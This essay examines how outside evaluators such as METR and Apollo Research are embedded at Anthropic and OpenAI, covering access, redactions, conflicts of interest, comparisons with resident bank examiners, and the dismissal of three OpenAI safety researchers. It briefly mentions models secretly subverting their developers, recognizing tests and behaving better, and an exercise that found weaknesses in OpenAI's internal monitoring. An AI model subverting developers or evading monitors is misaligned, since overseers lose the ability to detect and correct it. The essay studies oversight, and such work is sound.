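Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for how dangerous a model may become before the company has to do more to control it. An outsider can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether a model crossed a threshold. But the framework doesn't establish whether its thresholds cover the risks that matter, or how much evidence is enough to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

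Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

The disagreement was about a small difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

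A figure of 1.97 is below 2, but it is an estimate. If its standard error were 0.2, a normal distribution centered on 1.97 would put 44% of the probability above 2. If a threshold is only a number, the evaluator has to decide how sure the company must be of being on the right side.

METR had to decide much more for itself when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic's conclusion there rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In the version it published in May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and the reliance on people's impressions of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

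METR also noticed that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. This is the same kind of omission as the double bookings on the bicycle shop's page. METR had no checklist that included it, and an evaluator who only checked Anthropic's reasoning step by step could easily have missed it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes a third exercise, in which METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data. The team concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not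 have surprised them.

METR first had to choose a measure of improvement, and the choice affected the answer. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Choices of method therefore created at least as much uncertainty as statistical noise did.

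### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) explains that the company cannot make all its safety evidence public because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see this evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about it. It wants evaluators who understand how tests of AI models can go wrong and who own no equity in the company they evaluate.

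Six METR staff have what Anthropic calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and a workspace. The Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Its other evaluators, who include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

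Giving up the veto was a real change. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review done under the old terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change in the process. That is reassuring about this review but is weak evidence about vetoes in general, because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks.

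Redactions can still withhold much of the evidence the public would need to check an evaluator's conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

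The assessment began in August and let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so later work may fare better under the promise of narrow redactions. But "narrow" may refer to the permitted reasons for redacting, not the amount redacted. Even if a company removed only what would help its competitors, that could include most of the evidence about how it makes progress.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was meant to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Readers can notice a redaction, but they would not have known about the dropped check if METR hadn't disclosed it.

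Anthropic has little financial leverage over METR. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, only access and free use of the models, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But donors cannot provide access to Anthropic, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in the future if it criticizes redactions. The need for good relations had already shaped the process for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with several companies that gave them the option to leave quietly.

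### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. It had long let outside teams test its models before release, and it describes that earlier work as open-ended, with the teams applying their own methods. Under the agreements, outside teams can also study how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, but each team has an agreed scope.

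Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms. METR's main assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. METR looks for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and sets its own priorities within that run. It can test versions of the model saved during training and read records of what the model did. METR would not be looking at a smaller run that produced a worse problem, but the rule of assessing the largest run at least keeps a company from picking its best-behaved model.

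Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

This follows the design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Written claims make it hard for a company to redefine success afterwards, much as Rajasekaran's sprint contracts did for a generator. But as with the contracts, a risk that no claim covers may get no attention. For example, none of the four claims as worded covers what OpenAI would do after detecting subversion. Apollo will at least list the questions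 it could not assess.

Apollo has also accepted an unusual limit on what it may publish. Before it can publish something it learns by talking to an OpenAI employee, it needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI or its own proof. This protects OpenAI if an employee is mistaken or misunderstood. It also makes the most useful conversations, those about undocumented matters, the easiest for OpenAI to keep out of a report. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

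Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of AI models, mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. According to a report in *The Information* that he cites, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

The two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
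|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad, but Anthropic dropped one planned check | Agreed with each assessor; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | The models, data, records and staff that each assessment needs |
| Payment | METR takes none, but uses free tokens | METR takes none; OpenAI gives Apollo tools and computing power |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

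Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of that pledge, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The agreements could meet those commitments and still fall short of Altman's pledge, which went further than the accord.

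### What an evaluator gains and loses by moving in

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. An outsider with access only to the final model can do little about the first two problems.

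In an exercise METR published in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. It would have been very hard to look for these from outside the company.

But working in the same building also brings evaluators into contact with the company's reasoning, habits and people. In goal-free evaluation, a screener limits such contact, but no screener could do this for someone whose job is to read internal documents. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Rules for financial auditors would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest. One METR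 team member on the Anthropic assessment had been offered a job at Anthropic. The member declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

An extension of the earlier formula shows when closeness is worth its price. Let $a$ be the chance that the evaluator can look where an overlooked risk lies, and $r$ the chance that a finding reaches the public. Let $c$ now be the chance that the evaluator shares the company's oversight or excuses the problem. The expected number of overlooked risks that become public is

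$$P = n\,b\,a\,(1-c)\,r.$$

Suppose a company has overlooked ten risks. An outsider with $a = 0.3$, $c = 0.3$ and no redactions would reveal 2.1 of them. An evaluator inside the company with $a = 0.9$, $c = 0.5$ and $r = 0.8$ would reveal 3.6. Here the inside evaluator's greater access outweighs its greater deference, but if its $c$ rose above about 0.71, the outsider would reveal more. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $c$ for METR or anyone else in this position.

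### What happened to resident bank examiners

Anthropic likens the METR staff to resident bank examiners, government supervisors who work inside a single large bank. The best-known evidence about such examiners is discouraging. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. In the *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), Beim found that many people at the New York Fed thought examiners were too deferential to the banks and so looked less hard for problems. One person described seeing the "capture" of examiners begin within three weeks on the job.

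Closeness to the banks was only part of the problem. Examiners also feared contradicting their superiors, and the search for internal consensus watered down their findings. Moving the examiners back to the Fed's offices would not have changed that. Beim relied on interviews and did not compare resident examiners with those who worked elsewhere, so the report is good evidence of deference but weaker evidence that working inside the banks caused it.

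*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) offers a cleaner comparison of leniency, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule and apply the same rules. The federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking, but the state supervisors did seem to give more weight to the local economy. An evaluator can therefore be lenient without being corrupt, because it shares some of the evaluated party's concerns. Staff at METR and Anthropic who share a view of which AI risks matter could face a similar problem.

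Regulators have tried several remedies, including rotation, which typically limits an examiner to about five years in charge of a large bank. Rotation can lose knowledge, as the New York Fed learned at JPMorgan Chase. It had planned to examine the office whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion in 2012, but never did. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that a 2011 reorganization of the supervisory team had led to a significant loss of knowledge about that office, among other problems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on a single question, so frequent rotation would lose much of what they had learned. Having a second team review the conclusions without working at the company might preserve more knowledge.

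Beim recommended hiring examiners who would speak up. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011, assigned her to Goldman Sachs, and fired her after about seven months. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. Whoever was right, hiring outspoken people does little if they doubt they will be protected when they speak up.

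Bank examiners have an advantage over METR in that a bank cannot ask them to leave. In return, they keep most of their findings confidential and rely on their legal powers to make the bank change. METR has no such powers, so its influence depends largely on what it can publish. Redactions therefore reduce METR's influence more than they would reduce a bank examiner's.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

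An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

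The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a researcher can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still send it something through a channel the company forbids. OpenAI has good reason to enforce such rules, since employees who ignore them could leak customers' data or the details of a dangerous capability. But the public does not have the messages, the policies in force at the time, or the investigation's findings, so it cannot tell whether the three broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used a rule to punish them for unwelcome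 candor.

The effect on evaluators depends only partly on who was right. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after contact with METR may decide to answer only the questions asked. A compliance check would still work, since the evaluator knows which records to request. Discovery suffers more because it often starts when someone mentions a problem the evaluator had not thought to ask about. A clear rule on what employees may tell an evaluator would help both sides if it were agreed before the work starts and the evaluator could inspect it.

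### Terms that a company cannot change alone

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, and a direct line to its board. They also want companies to embed several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements. This would help catch errors that one organization shares with the company, provided the organizations differ enough from each other.

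The signatories accept redactions, but only through a time-limited process and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. These limits might not have changed much in METR's assessment, because Anthropic could have defended its redactions as protecting intellectual property. It might help more if the redactions themselves expired, which the signatories do not ask for. Details of Anthropic's bottlenecks in October 2026 will probably be much less useful to competitors a year or two later, but outsiders could still use them to check whether METR's judgment was sound.

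The signatories also ask for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues when an evaluator reports unflattering findings. METR's funding already seems fairly safe from the companies' displeasure, but the companies could still restrict its access, and donors can't prevent that.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as *Transformer* reported in December 2026. Companies could no longer end an evaluation by withdrawing an invitation, which would make the evaluations more like bank supervision. The law alone would not prevent the deference that Beim described, since the examiners at the New York Fed also had legal powers.
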